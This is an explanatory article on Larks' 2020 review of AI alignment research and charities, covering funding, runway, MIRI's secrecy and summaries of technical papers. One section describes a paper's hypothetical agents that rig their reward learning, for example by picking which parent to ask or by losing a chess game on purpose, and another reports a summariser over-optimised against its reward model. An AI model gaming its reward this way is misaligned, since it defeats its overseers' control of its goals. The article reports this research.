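# Larks' 2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

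## What was the 2020 review, and how did it judge research groups?

The *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is a long survey of research on the safety of artificial intelligence from about December 2019 to November 2020, written to help individual donors decide which research groups to fund. Larks, a donor who writes under that pseudonym, posted it on 21 December 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving and careers to do as much good as possible. It also appeared on LessWrong, a site for essays on reasoning and AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field post their work. The review was the fifth in a yearly series that began in 2016, and a sixth followed in 2021.

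Larks compared the job to the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities for donors, and of securities analysts, who study companies for potential investors. The second comparison is closer, because Larks came from institutional investment and kept its habits of reading what is public, comparing an organisation's output with its cost, and checking how much cash is left. GiveWell can estimate how many lives a health charity saves, but nobody has a comparable unit for a paper on the theory of AI, so most of the weighing in the review is personal judgement.

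### Basic terms

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The review mostly covers work on systems at least as capable as humans, which the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many alignment researchers see such systems as an existential risk, one that could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Larks separated this risk from "near-term issues", the review's label for concerns about present AI such as bias, privacy and job losses. Most of the review's readers came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good.

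Readers from that movement tend to ask about the marginal donation, meaning what one more gift would change given what a group already has. Even for an excellent group, that can be close to nothing if a large funder would have given the money anyway or if the group cannot find people to hire. The largest funder in the field in 2020 was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on how to give away more than $15 billion.

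### From papers to a judgement

Larks gathered papers, books, reports and forum posts from December 2019 to November 2020, including December 2019 because the review came out too early to cover December 2020. Larks included a piece if it was mainly about AI or general strategy on existential risk, and admitted judging this by feel. Larks listed each piece under its first author's group, with a short summary, a topic tag and often an opinion, then compared the group's output with its spending. The review ends with Larks's own decision about where to donate, rather than a score or ranking, and puts that decision in a simple cipher so that readers can decide for themselves first.

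This gives a sense of average cost-effectiveness, or how much good work a group produced for all the money it spent. To judge what a donor's next gift would do, Larks also looked at reserves, since a group short of cash may have to drop plans if the gift doesn't arrive, while one with two years' budget in the bank will probably carry on as before.

Judging a group by one year's papers also assumes that they are a fair sample of what it can do. Larks hoped that output did not vary too much from year to year and tried to flag exceptions, but this assumption was weak in 2020. The pandemic led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to spend about 20% less than planned. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how to break hard questions into small ones that people can check, spent about $1.2 million against a plan of around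 $2.5 million because it hired slowly and ended its experiments with human participants. Papers also appear some time after the money for them is spent, so some early 2020 papers must have been funded from 2019 budgets.

Larks chose to work mainly from public material, arguing that inside information tends to favour whoever one is socially close to and that readers can check a published paper for themselves. This left out much of the field's discussion, which took place in private documents that Larks could not see. Larks asked the groups directly for their financial figures, but not every group answered. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, contacted Larks only after publication, to explain that it could not share them but would still appreciate donations.

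Before posting, Larks sent draft sections to thirteen of the organisations for comment. This catches factual errors and lets the groups make their case before donors read the review. In the 2019 edition, for example, Larks mentioned at one group's suggestion that a leading philosophy journal had accepted a paper by its researchers. In 2020, Larks disclosed a summer fellowship at that same group many years earlier, some brief volunteering for an EA charity, and contract work that Larks's wife had done for Open Philanthropy, but reported no financial ties beyond being a donor. Larks had declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy in 2019 because of a conflict of interest, but the 2020 edition discusses it, sometimes critically. Larks also reported generally taking the proofs and simulation results in the papers on trust.

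### Track record, and what counts as output

Larks wrote that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area look for a very clever person who understands the problem and then back that person. Larks saw a good deal of merit in this approach but relied on it less than those funders did, and gave more weight to what a group had already produced. This was because the approach risks rewarding people who talk well or whom the funder already knows, and because it is of little use to small donors, who have no practical way to pay an individual researcher.

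This puts new groups at a disadvantage, because all their value lies in the future. Larks accepted this, arguing that charities should raise money as start-ups do, first from people who know them well and then from the general public once outsiders can verify their quality. The argument requires early funders who choose well, and Larks's own complaint about Bay Area funders gives some reason to doubt that. Larks answered that people with close knowledge should also use track records more, as a check on their biases. As a concession to the other side, Larks had started asking each group who had joined or left, and found that groups were far more eager to mention arrivals than departures.

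Larks counted papers as a group's output and mostly left outreach aside. One reason was that interest in AI safety had grown a lot, but it was hard to tell whose efforts had caused this, whereas anyone can read a paper. Larks also believed that progress has to come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work does this better than popular or political campaigning.

The restriction works badly for some groups. AI Impacts, which studies how fast AI is likely to advance, keeps much of its work on continually revised web pages, so it has few dated publications to assess. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports university groups, for example by hiring engineers and assistants for them, so most of its value shows up in other people's papers. Larks, who admits to not being a technical expert, also found technical papers much harder to evaluate than strategy essays,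 but thought the technical papers were much more valuable.

Larks also complained that as the field gained money and respect, it had attracted a considerable amount of weak work, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics" (ML being machine learning). Larks thought peer review was extremely bad at dealing with such papers. Most people ignore them, which Larks thought did harm, since weak work can put off strong newcomers and use up scarce funding, and not everyone can tell which work is weak. Several times Larks had seen respected people take seriously work that Larks found pointless, or had learnt only by chance that someone had good arguments against work Larks had admired.

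Even so, Larks largely kept to the custom of silence and named no offenders, which limits what a donor can infer from an omission. Larks may have thought a missing paper was bad, or may never have had time to open it. The same complaint appears in the 2019 edition, where a reader objected that the simple idea might be right, and that even if it is wrong, a very clear explanation of why would help draw people into the field.

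### Runway

Runway is the number of years a group could run on its cash and pledges at next year's planned budget. Larks calculated it as:

runway = (cash and pledges) / (2021 budget)

CHAI had $3.892 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend $2.2 million in 2021, so its runway was 3.892 / 2.2 = 1.8 years. Nine groups supplied figures complete enough for this calculation. Besides those already mentioned, they were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that does mathematical work on alignment; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies many kinds of disaster; the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, which prioritizes preventing suffering; AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together for short research projects; and Convergence, a very small group that works on strategy.

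| Group | Spent in 2020 | Budget for 2021 | Cash and pledges | Runway as printed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1,650,000 | $2,200,000 | $3,892,000 | 1.8 |
| MIRI | $7,500,000 | $6,500,000 | $13,380,000 | 2.1 |
| GCRI | $300,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | 1.5 |
| BERI | $3,120,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,400,000 | 1 |
| Ought | $1,200,000 | $1,400,000 | $3,100,000 | 2.2 |
| CLR | $1,100,000 | $1,800,000 | $950,000 | 0.6 |
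| AI Impacts | $300,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 | 0.95 |
| AI Safety Camp | $11,162 | $53,000 | $28,851 | 0.5 |
| Convergence | $13,000 | $30,000 | $37,000 | 1.2 |

Eight of the nine results match the formula, allowing for rounding. The exception is CLR, whose figures give 0.53, while Larks printed 0.6. The review does not explain the difference, but Larks may have subtracted from CLR's budget the 15% of costs that a Swiss foundation had agreed to pay. That would give 0.62, and Larks subtracted committed funding in this way in the 2018 edition.

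Larks called the calculation "very naïve" and offered the results only as suggestive. One weakness is that it divides a group's money by its planned spending, so a group that intends to grow looks more urgent to fund than one that intends to stay the same size. AI Safety Camp, for example, hoped to spend almost five times as much in 2021 as it had in 2020. It had enough money for half a year under that plan, but for more than two and a half years at its 2020 rate of spending. The calculation is also a problem for university centres. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics group at Oxford, told Larks that runway meant little in its case because it has to fund each employee in full for several years.

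Larks considered reserves because charities and donors want different things from them. Charities like to hold large reserves, which Larks thought reasonable for organizations that have no product to sell and depend on the whims of donors. Donors would rather see the money spent, since next year's donations can fund next year's projects and a charity with very large reserves no longer has to convince anyone of its value. Larks was therefore not fully convinced by appeals from groups that wanted much more than 18 months or so of reserves. A group with a year's reserves in December would also have whatever it raised that month, giving it a margin of safety before the next round of appeals.

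In the 2018 edition, Larks set the limit on reserves at one year and considered its effects. If charities want bigger reserves than donors will pay for, they may cut back their work to make the money last. Donors will then decide that the smaller programme needs smaller reserves, and the cycle will repeat until the most cautious charities have shrunk to nothing and the money has gone to groups that spend it promptly, which Larks considered a good outcome.

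Some charities treated 18 months of runway as a minimum. When MIRI (2017) appealed for $850,000 that December, it argued in part that the money would let it double its research team without its runway falling below 18 months. By the end of 2020, CHAI, MIRI and Ought clearly had more than that. Ought was not seeking donations from the public, and MIRI described its funding as good and ran no winter fundraiser. GCRI had exactly 18 months, but it told Larks that its core operations had closer to one year.

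### Why cost per paper would mislead

Larks did not calculate the ratio of spending to works, and the arithmetic that follows is not in the review.

GCRI spent $300,000 in 2020, and the review summarizes four of its works, or $75,000 per work. CHAI spent $1.65 million and has ten, or $165,000 each. MIRI spent $7.5 million and has three, or $2.5 million each. Taken at face value, these figures make GCRI more than thirty times as productive as MIRI.

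Both figures are wrong, for different reasons. CHAI's ten works are only a sample, because Larks wrote that its members produce a huge quantity of research, far more than the review could cover, so the real cost per work must be lower. The ten also include a new edition of a standard textbook, which is counted the same as a short paper. GCRI's list is probably closer to complete, but one of its four works is about defending the planet against asteroids, which a donor interested only in AI might not want to count.

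MIRI's figure is the least informative, because most of its research was secret. Its spending that year also paid for places outside Berkeley where staff could live and work together during the pandemic. The three works are forum posts that Larks picked out as insightful. They don't include Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which MIRI named as one of the two most interesting pieces of research it had written up publicly that year.

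### Judging research that nobody outside can read

MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default" from then on, staying inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", which means replacing vague ideas about minds and goals with precise ones, and it could not tell in advance what a precise idea might lead to.

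It gave two comparisons for MIRI's insights. Interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds, makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should publish them widely. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and insights of that sort might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

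MIRI also gave reasons to do with how its staff worked. Researchers who knew they would have to publish avoided ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time away from research. MIRI did not think outsiders were losing much, comparing its current output to Faraday's notebooks before Maxwell turned the physics into equations. It acknowledged that the policy might disappoint people interested in the field.

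Larks argued that donors who fund secret research on a group's word that it is important will eventually fund a charlatan or an idle team, but that refusing to fund it gives researchers a financial reason to publish dangerous findings. Larks thought there were strong arguments for MIRI's secrecy policy but found that it made MIRI very difficult to evaluate. In the 2018 edition, Larks had suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones. Larks remarked that if such an arrangement existed, MIRI had not disclosed it.

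Readers had debated this under the 2019 edition. A researcher whose work MIRI funded, and who published most of it, agreed that donors may fairly judge a group on its public output alone, but denied that a policy of secrecy should disqualify it. Donors can still judge the public output even if the group has other work it doesn't publish. The researcher compared this to overheads, which don't directly benefit the donor but don't by themselves make a charity bad. This seems right, but it means treating the public work as a minimum and asking whether that minimum justifies the whole budget, which is a demanding test for a group that spends $7.5 million a year and releases little.

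Another reader worried less about abuse and thought secrecy had not reduced scrutiny much, since outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was open. The same reader teased Larks for fearing both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the best research in the field. However, the two fears are compatible for someone who cannot see the research.

Larks and the reader also disagreed about how far to trust MIRI's reports about itself. MIRI had said in 2019 that progress was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such statements mostly reflect how inclined each organisation is to sell itself. The reader thought an unflattering report was better evidence than that, and was right to take the warning seriously. On 21 December 2020, the day the review went up, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research directions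 it had begun in 2017. Its executive director, Nate Soares, judged that they had "largely failed", and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirmed that MIRI was scaling them back. Larks added a note about the change four days later.

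## Which groups and papers did it cover, and what did it make of them?

Larks summarised 107 works in the review. Of these, 95 came from 17 groups, and the other 12 are in a section for research from elsewhere. Besides the groups already described, Larks covered the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge. Larks also covered the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against autonomous weapons; and the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

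| Kind | Group | Works | Larks's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | FHI | 23 | Very impressive in the past |
| | CHAI | 10 | Good links with mainstream academia |
| | CSER | 10 | More productive and focused than before |
| | Leverhulme | 8 | Mainly near-term issues |
| | Global Priorities Institute | 7 | Philosophy, much of it relevant to alignment |
| | CSET | 2 | Mainly near-term issues |
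| Independent institute | AI Impacts | 6 | Influential work on sudden progress |
| | GCRI | 4 | No overall verdict |
| | MIRI | 3 | Strong, but too secretive to evaluate easily |
| | CLR | 3 | Thoughtful, but with misguided ethics |
| | Convergence | 3 | No overall verdict |
| | Ought | 2 | Experimental results not very encouraging |
| | FLI | 1 | Very good podcast |
| Company laboratory | OpenAI | 6 | A leader, with a significant focus on safety |
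| | DeepMind | 4 | Very sophisticated safety team |
| Support and training | AI Safety Camp | 1 | Potentially very valuable |
| | BERI | 0 | A potentially attractive way to help universities |
| Funder | Open Philanthropy | 2 | Extremely detailed forecasting |

The review also has entries for Median Group, which works on AI strategy in Berkeley, and AI Pulse, a policy group at UCLA's law school. Neither entry includes summaries, because Larks found no relevant research from either group in 2020.

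The tally assigns each work by its first author, so DeepMind's own entry has only four, but its researchers helped write six of the works listed under FHI and CHAI.

### Topics and citations

Larks gave every work but one a topic tag, so readers can search the page by subject. Larks chose the nineteen tags informally. "AgentFoundations" covers mathematical theories of what an agent is, and "IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning) covers ways to infer people's goals from what they do. "Amplification" covers ways to help people oversee AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly, and "Corrigibility" covers designs that let people correct a system or switch it off.

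The most common tags are Forecasting (18 works), Strategy (16), Politics (11) and NearAI (11), which together cover just over half the total. ValueLearning has seven works, AgentFoundations has six, and Transparency, which concerns understanding what AI systems are doing, has one. This balance is odd, given that Larks thought technical papers much more valuable and wrote that many strategy pieces added little. It mostly reflects what the groups work on, since FHI, CSER, Leverhulme and AI Impacts produced 35 of the 56 works with the four most common tags.

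Larks also reported how often other researchers had cited each group's work between 2016 and 2020, using rankings by Riedel and Deibel, who separated technical work from "meta" work, which includes strategy and policy. In technical work, CHAI ranked second, and Larks described both MIRI and OpenAI as third. In meta work, FHI was far ahead, GCRI was second, and Larks described both CSER and Leverhulme as third.

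The repeated third places may be ties or mistakes. Larks didn't rank any group first in technical work, but DeepMind is the obvious candidate because its entry has no rank. The ranks also cover five years, while the review covers one, so MIRI could rank third despite publishing little in 2020.

### Learning what people want

Most of the summaries are a few sentences long, and many readers would have relied on them without opening the papers. Three of the technical summaries concern reinforcement learning, which trains a system, or "agent", to maximize a numerical reward set by a rule called the reward function. Programmers find it hard to write a reward function that captures everything they want, so researchers have looked for ways to let the agent learn it from people.

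*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Such an agent can gain by influencing its learning so that it ends up with a reward that is easy to earn. In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

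Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process "riggable". They subtract 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor.

They define two properties that would prevent this kind of behaviour:

- A process is **unriggable** if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen.
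- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the learning is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the answer.

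Larks wrote that the paper proves the two properties are broadly the same. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only on average and with a large enough set of possible environments. A chess example in the paper shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides which colour an agent plays, and the agent gets a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for the two colours. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap and then lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

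Larks's summary is close to the paper's abstract and fair as a short description, but it doesn't make clear which failures go with which property. An agent will knowingly accept less reward under every possible goal only if its learning is riggable.

Larks found the paper's final experiment, in which an agent moves around a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope, hard to follow. In one version both parents would say "doctor", so the agent avoids asking them and takes the money. It expects 4.9 points for this but scores −0.1 under the correct reward function. The paper also describes a remedy: base the reward on what a parent would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default route. An agent trained this way fetches the stethoscope and earns 0.9. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable,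 which makes the remedy hard to combine with human correction.

### Exploring without disaster

An agent that learns by trial and error also has to decide when to stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up.

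To keep that guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything. However often an action has failed, the agent can't rule out that one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever. If each attempt at some course of action has at least a probability ε > 0 of causing disaster, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.004%.

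The agent is therefore certain either to suffer a disaster or to lose any ability to cause one. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have ways to destroy itself.

Larks summarised this well, including the exception for traps that stop working after a while, and pointed out that nobody wants an AGI that is certain to wipe out humanity while learning the best strategy. The summary omits an assumption that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. The omission matters little, because the result holds for all existing agents of this kind even without the assumption.

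But the guarantee doesn't apply to every learning agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, lacks it because AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The paper treats this caution as reasonable.

Larks also noted that an agent would need a mentor to avoid such dangers. The paper describes Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. Its safety therefore depends on having a mentor people can trust not to cause the disaster.

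### Comparing reward functions

Researchers need to check that a learned reward function matches the one they intended. They usually train an agent on the learned function and watch what it does, but this can miss mistakes. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, it will still correctly go to A. The mistake shows only when A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

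Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that compares the functions directly. The difficulty is that two functions can assign different numbers and still recommend the same behaviour. This always happens when

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after action a, λ is a positive number, γ is the discount on future rewards, and Φ gives each state a number. The Φ terms add a bonus or penalty for moving between states, but they don't change which strategy is best.

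EPIC first removes the effect of these terms by adjusting each reward with averages over states and actions. It then measures the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Larks wrote that EPIC shows whether two reward functions are the same "at least relative to a certain environment", and that they might differ in a larger one. This is only partly right, because EPIC doesn't depend on where actions lead in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two functions limits the loss from optimising the wrong one, even in untested environments. This guarantee is EPIC's main advantage over watching a trained agent. The proof assumes that the possible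 states and actions stay the same, and that the set of transitions covers what the best strategies would do, so Larks's warning is correct if the larger environment has new states.

Larks also suggested using the distance to measure how well an agent has learned the intended reward. This requires a known reward to compare with, which Gleave and colleagues said is rarely available outside benchmarks.

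According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC's averaging step has a weakness because it uses the learned reward function on transitions unlike those in its training data, where the function's values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still discusses EPIC as a way to compare rewards directly.

### Human feedback, GPT-3 and timelines

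Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied reward learning to language models at OpenAI. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. If the model gives two summaries scores of r₁ and r₀, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

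1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They penalised the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a larger version of the first model, with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 65% even after an adjustment for length.

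Larks reported that the system beat human summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. This is true for Reddit, but its news summaries were only nearly as good as the human ones. Larks joked that the human news summaries were hardly Shakespeare, and the paper offers some support for this, since people preferred an article's first three sentences to its official summary.

Larks also liked the point that the model had learned the reviewers' preference for longer summaries. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

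Larks noted that the researchers also tested how strongly they could optimise against the reward model before the summaries got worse. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with much stronger optimisation, people rated them lower even as the reward model scored them higher. OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT in 2022, and it became a standard part of training chat assistants.

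*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. The researchers tested whether it could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, usually 10 to 100, without further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of the best specially trained systems that also had to answer without looking anything up.

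Larks wrote of GPT-3 that with enough parameters, and enough co-authors (a joke about the paper's 31 authors), the model gains "something like general purpose intelligence". The claim about intelligence is Larks's own, not the paper's. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognising patterns from its training, and they reported poor results on some tests of reading and logical inference.

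Larks was more careful in comparing GPT-3 with specially trained models, saying that it could beat them on some tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) agrees and names two well-known language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, as exceptions. Larks's broader guess looks right in hindsight, since ChatGPT and other general-purpose assistants were developed from models like GPT-3.

The sixth work is a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation training an AI system that could transform the world would take, and when someone would be able to afford it. Since nobody knows the amount, the report uses several "anchors", such as the computation that evolution performed in producing humans. It then accounts for cheaper computing and better algorithms. Larks gave doubling times of two to three years for both. If each doubled every two and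 a half years, each would improve 16-fold in a decade, making a given result 256 times cheaper.

Larks called Cotra's report "supremely detailed" and impossible to do justice to. The summary explains the report's method but leaves out its answer, a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. That is a serious omission for donors, because the date affects how soon their money needs to produce results. In 2022 Cotra revised the median to about 2040.

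### What it missed, and how the field changed

Rohin Shah, a CHAI researcher who ran a regular digest of new research called the Alignment Newsletter, said the review was a "stark demonstration" of how much work the newsletter missed. He said the newsletter mostly covered technical alignment, while Larks included many groups working on existential risk more broadly. Most of the works are tagged as forecasting, strategy, politics or near-term issues, which supports his explanation. Larks praised the newsletter highly and recommended Shah's review of 2018 and 2019 to readers who wanted to know what researchers were working on rather than where to donate.

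The review also missed some technical work. A reader of the 2021 edition asked why neither it nor the 2020 edition mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Larks agreed that it seemed to belong with MIRI's research and said it might go into the review later. This was a large omission, since MIRI had singled the theory out.

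Surveys like this date quickly. The 2021 edition has seven summaries for FHI, down from 23, partly because FHI's AI governance team had left to form a separate organisation. It also has an entry for Anthropic, a new AI company. New papers under FHI cover the truthfulness of language models, a subject with no tag of its own in Larks's 2020 list or the tally above.

Research on the inner workings of AI systems was also growing. In the 2021 edition, Larks wondered whether methods for understanding individual neurons in image models would work on language models. A researcher replied that their team had published a first attempt the day before. The team could explain some attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words, but not yet individual neurons.

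Another reader later asked for a 2022 edition, saying that newer overviews of technical alignment were useful but less helpful for deciding where to donate. Larks's 2020 edition arranges papers by organisation, which lets a donor see each group's work beside its finances. This makes a subject such as reward learning harder to follow, because the papers on it are split between FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind.

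## Why was it wary of political and policy work?

Larks thought AI would become safer mainly by winning over AI researchers, and worried that political campaigning would turn them away. The review describes success as a "research flywheel", after the heavy wheel that gathers speed with each push:

1. Researchers identify interesting problems. This attracts people who want to help, people who enjoy a puzzle and people who think the problems look solvable.
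2. They solve some of the problems, which gives the field credibility and prestige and attracts more people.
3. The larger field starts again.

In this model, the same work makes progress on safety and enlarges the field. In the 2021 edition, Larks added that the process should end with AI researchers choosing safer techniques voluntarily. More of them would have come to care about safety, and workers, managers and specialist investors would want them to use those techniques. Larks wrote that this theory "does not operate via politicians, governments or voters" and named China as a weak spot in it.

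Larks left strategy essays out of the cycle, except those comparing technical approaches, because many added little and people already interested in the field would write them anyway. Larks also saw some value in works that argue for the field's importance, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Haydn Belfield of CSER took a similar view of researchers' importance in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), concluding that AI workers would probably keep significant power to change things through activism. Larks agreed, but pointed out that Belfield hadn't discussed how to get these workers to care about the right things.

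### The argument against pushing for policy

Larks's argument has four premises:

1. On technical subjects, governments and civil servants make policy in consultation with outside experts and under pressure from lobbyists.
2. They will enact no useful AI policy without a consensus among experts, such as leading machine learning researchers.
3. Pushing directly for regulation makes that consensus less likely, because researchers will see it as an attack.
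4. Researchers who resent safety law will be harder to persuade to take extra precautions voluntarily, and the law itself may not work.

Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public is "probably negative in expectation", meaning that it would probably do more harm than good on average.

Larks supported this with three comparisons. Researchers might mistake AI campaigners for ignorant opponents of technology, like those who campaigned against GM foods. The debate might split into two hostile sides, as the climate change debate had. Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of where scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules, but many of the people who first raised concerns about it were scientists, and the rules had basically ended progress in nuclear power and so done great harm to the climate.

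The climate comparison is the weakest of the three because climate scientists reached a broad consensus despite the political fight. The case suggests that expert agreement may not be enough to produce good policy, but it doesn't show that campaigning prevents experts from agreeing.

The nuclear comparison supports persuading scientists first. Whether it also counts against regulation depends on how fast the reader wants AI to advance. Elsewhere in the review, Larks wrote that without AI research that disregards safety, there would be little risk or hurry. A rule that slowed such research would therefore have a benefit to weigh against its harm.

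### Near-term issues

Larks also objected to work on near-term issues, arguing that many of the concerns were exaggerated or mistaken. Self-driving cars risked only local tragedies unless someone hacked them all to crash at once, and companies had good reasons to prevent accidents. Larks expected new jobs to replace lost ones until AGI arrived, when there would be bigger things to worry about. Larks called concerns about algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups unfairly, "essentially political", but granted that they had some connection to the problem of teaching AI systems human values.

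Some people defend this work as a way to introduce newcomers to the larger risks. Larks found that "somewhat disingenuous" and thought it could backfire, because people who see through a bad argument about jobs may stop listening. As an example, Larks cited a paper that rejected a precautionary approach to AI because it had rejected bad arguments about unemployment.

Larks also thought that these concerns led to harmful policies. His main example was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data. Larks wrote that GDPR and similar rules, including the US health privacy law HIPAA, had made many good things much harder, such as tracking the pandemic, but gave no figures.

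Larks also relayed a speculation that near-term ethics might work as a kind of immune response to worries about extinction. Someone asked about extinction can reply that AI ethics is very important and that they are already working on privacy.

Several works in the review argue the opposite. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that dividing AI issues into near-term and long-term hides important differences and causes misunderstandings. They proposed comparing issues by their impacts, certainty and scale, and by the capabilities of the AI involved. Algorithmic discrimination, for example, already happens but could affect inequality for a long time.

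Larks replied that categories are meant to summarise, and that no confusion had arisen that the new ones would clear up. In the paper's main example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni misread Bostrom. Larks thought Etzioni would have been closer to the truth if he had relied on the stereotype of long-term concerns. This is a fair answer on misunderstandings, but Larks's only response to the example of discrimination and inequality was to call it a political and mistaken concern that everyone would class as short-term.

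Other researchers defended near-term work because it might help with long-term problems. Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested that AI researchers who discuss present problems may be taking a first step towards admitting larger ones. Anthony Aguirre of FLI argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would be practice for regulating AI in general. Larks reported both ideas without arguing against them, and praised Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) for connecting near-term worries with long-term ones.

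### Verdicts on particular works

CSER's response to a European Commission consultation recommended strict rules for AI. Larks noted that these mostly covered near-term issues and saw no explicit mention of catastrophic risks, but thought some of the rules might help in the long run. Larks also wondered whether the writers hoped to slow AI progress by making AI hard to deploy in the EU, but acknowledged that they denied this.

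Larks had a higher opinion of Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), praising its detailed analysis and the idea that technical progress can strengthen demands for governance by showing that companies could meet them. But Larks thought Critch was too trusting about issues like fairness, and objected to Critch supporting GDPR on the grounds that more regulation is desirable, whether or not it is good regulation.

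In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal worried that people too often picture AI as white. Larks gave the paper only two sentences. He replied that it would be about as plausible, or implausible, to complain if robots were pictured as black, since "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. This is more a quip than a rebuttal, because both pictures could be objectionable.

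*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, is about advanced AI, so Larks objected to it for different reasons. It proposes that AI companies make a binding commitment now to donate part of any enormous future profits, such as those above 1% of world economic output. The commitment costs little today because such profits are unlikely. Larks was glad to see new ideas about governance but thought this one would do little to reduce existential risk, especially compared with encouraging AI companies to merge.

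In comments on the proposal, Larks also argued that it would discourage investment. Suppose a project returns 20% before tax, tax takes 25% of the profit and the clause takes another 50%. The return falls to:

20% × (1 − 0.25 − 0.50) = 5%

Larks thought this would almost certainly be too low to make the project worthwhile. The calculation assumes that companies can't deduct the donation from their taxes and uses the proposal's highest rate, which would apply only to profits above a very high threshold. O'Keefe accepted that the clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

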